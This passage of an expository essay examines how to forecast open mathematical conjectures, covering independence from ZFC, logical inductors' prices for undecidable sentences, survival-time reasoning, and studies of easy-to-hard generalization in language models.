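The argument fails for the twin prime conjecture. If the conjecture is false, there is a last pair of primes that differ by 2, but no finite calculation can confirm that a given pair is the last. No finite list of pairs can confirm that the conjecture is true either, so an independence proof would leave both possibilities open.

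| Conjecture | If it is false, must a finite calculation be able to refute it? | If it is independent of ZFC |
|---|---|---|
| Goldbach | yes | true |
| Riemann hypothesis | yes | true |
| Jacobian, two variables | yes | true |
| Collatz | no | could be either |
| Twin prime | no | could be either |
| P ≠ NP | no | could be either |

The Riemann hypothesis qualifies because Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is equivalent to an inequality that a computer can check for each whole number separately. The two-variable Jacobian conjecture also qualifies, because a known algorithm could in principle decide whether a counterexample exists for each degree. A counterexample to the Collatz conjecture might be a sequence that returns to its starting number, which anyone could check, or one that grows forever, which might be impossible to confirm. If P = NP, a fast algorithm exists, but there might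 be no proof that it always works.

Goldbach's conjecture could be false even if nobody ever settles it, because the smallest counterexample could be too large for any computer to reach.

### How a logical inductor prices an independent sentence

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the goal of a logical inductor as predicting which statements the axioms will prove or disprove. The axioms neither prove nor disprove an independent sentence, and the probability the inductor assigns to it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

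The price can't fall to zero because a trader with \$1 could then exploit it, which no efficient trader can do to a logical inductor. The trader would buy one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than \$1 in total. If the price kept falling toward zero, the trader would end up with unlimited shares, and each could still be worth \$1 because no refutation ever arrives. A similar trader that bets against the sentence keeps the price from rising to 1.

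This rules out very little. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit is at least $C\cdot 2^{-k}$, where $C$ is a fixed positive constant and $k$ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. For $k = 100$, the bound is about $C\cdot 10^{-30}$. If the probability assigned to CH converges to 20% instead of 80%, no label will ever correct it.

The price can also stay below 100% for a sentence that the argument about Goldbach's conjecture shows to be true. "Peano arithmetic is consistent" has the same form as Goldbach's conjecture, because any contradiction would have a finite proof that a computer could check. A logical inductor that learns from Peano arithmetic becomes almost certain that no proof of a contradiction has fewer than a million symbols, or any other particular number. But its price for the general statement stays below 100% forever, because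 the axioms also allow number systems with extra, infinitely large "numbers", and some of these systems contain an infinitely long "proof" of a contradiction.

The same would happen to Goldbach's conjecture if it were independent of the axioms in use. The price of each new case would approach 1, but the price of the whole conjecture would not, even though the conjecture would be true. So the limiting price of an independent sentence isn't a reliable probability that the sentence is true.

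Stronger axioms can settle some statements that weaker ones leave open. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so a logical inductor that learns from ZFC will assign that statement a probability approaching 1, but its probability that ZFC is consistent will not approach 1. Because the inductor keeps the probabilities of independent sentences away from 0 and 1, it can also take on new axioms later. If mathematicians adopt an axiom that decides CH, the inductor can treat it as given, and its updated probabilities form a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms.

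### Is a long wait evidence?

For most open conjectures, nobody has shown whether they are independent. But the fact that a conjecture is still open may be evidence about whether it is true.

Let $p$ be the probability that a new conjecture is true, and let $S_T(t)$ and $S_F(t)$ be the shares of true and false conjectures that are still open after $t$ years. Of all conjectures, a fraction $p\,S_T(t)$ are true and still open, and a fraction $(1-p)\,S_F(t)$ are false and still open. The probability that a conjecture still open after $t$ years is true is therefore

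$$\frac{p\,S_T(t)}{p\,S_T(t)+(1-p)\,S_F(t)}.$$

Suppose 700 of 1,000 conjectures are true, and mathematicians settle true ones at a rate of 0.5% a year and false ones at 1%. After a century, about 425 true conjectures and 110 false ones are still open, so the probability that an open conjecture is true has risen from 70% to 79%. If the two rates are swapped, 258 true and 182 false conjectures are still open, and the probability has fallen to 59%. If the rates are equal, how long a conjecture has been open is no evidence of whether it is true.

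The rates have to come from settled conjectures, and early labels may fit very different rates. In the earlier example, two possibilities look identical at first, but a conjecture still open after 50 years has an 86% chance of being true if 70% of all the conjectures are true, and a 29% chance if 35% are.

Over very long periods, the result depends on conjectures that nobody will ever settle. Suppose again that 70% of conjectures are true, and that 5% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones stay open forever. Then a conjecture that is never settled has a 37% chance of being true. Swapping the 5% and 20% raises that chance to 90%, and it is impossible to tell from the labels which rates are right.

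The formula also needs rates that reflect how hard people were looking for a proof or a counterexample, which was a problem with the unit distance conjecture. Raising a forecast because of a conjecture's age can also count the same evidence twice. For example, the Metaculus forecasters who gave the Riemann hypothesis 92% already knew it had been open since 1859.

### Does training on easy questions help with hard ones?

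A predictor trained on settled conjectures could still be useful for those that are never settled if its skill carries over to harder questions. Researchers have tested this kind of transfer on questions with known answers, with mixed results.

Peter Hase and colleagues gave an optimistic answer in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). When they showed the model Mixtral-8x7B ten worked examples before a college-level question, third-grade examples helped almost as much as college-level ones.

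Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They sorted the questions in each of six benchmarks, two of them mathematical, into ten difficulty levels based on how thousands of language models had performed on them. They then trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighboring levels and less at more distant ones, where some models ended up worse than before training.

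The two studies may disagree partly because they define "hard" differently. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little connection with how difficult questions were for models. A set of questions that people call hard may therefore contain many that are easy for a model, which would make transfer look better than it is.

The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to imitate correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that this was the only method that didn't improve performance on harder versions of a task after training on easy ones, and that reinforcement learning worked best.

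Results for reinforcement learning on mathematics are less clear. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training a model with 7 billion parameters on easy problems raised its score on one set of competition problems from 43% to 55%, but lowered its score on the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 27% to 20%. That exam has only 30 problems a year, so the drop is two problems and could be chance. Increasing the difficulty gradually may work better. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model trained in stages could solve some problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts. Variety seems to help too, since models in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) generally did better after training on a mixture than after training on only very easy or only very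 hard mathematics.

These experiments test whether a model can find an answer, not whether it can judge how likely a statement is to be true. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) comes closer by training simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. Probes trained only on easy examples did just slightly worse on hard ones, even when the model was giving false answers. But such a probe detects information already in the model, which may not include the answer to an open conjecture.

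All these studies also depend on an answer key for the hard questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that researchers can't measure transfer directly if they can't evaluate performance on the task they care about. Kordi and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to subjects where reliable answers are hard to obtain.

A tester can at least measure how performance changes with difficulty among settled conjectures. For example, the tester could split the 147 OEIS conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 settled by how much each cost to settle, remove closely related conjectures, train a predictor on the cheaper half, and score it on the more expensive half. If the predictor did much worse on the expensive half, it would probably do worse still on the 345 conjectures that Opus failed to settle. If it did equally well, that would be some evidence that it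 works on conjectures that a somewhat larger budget could settle, but little evidence about any that have no proof or refutation at all.
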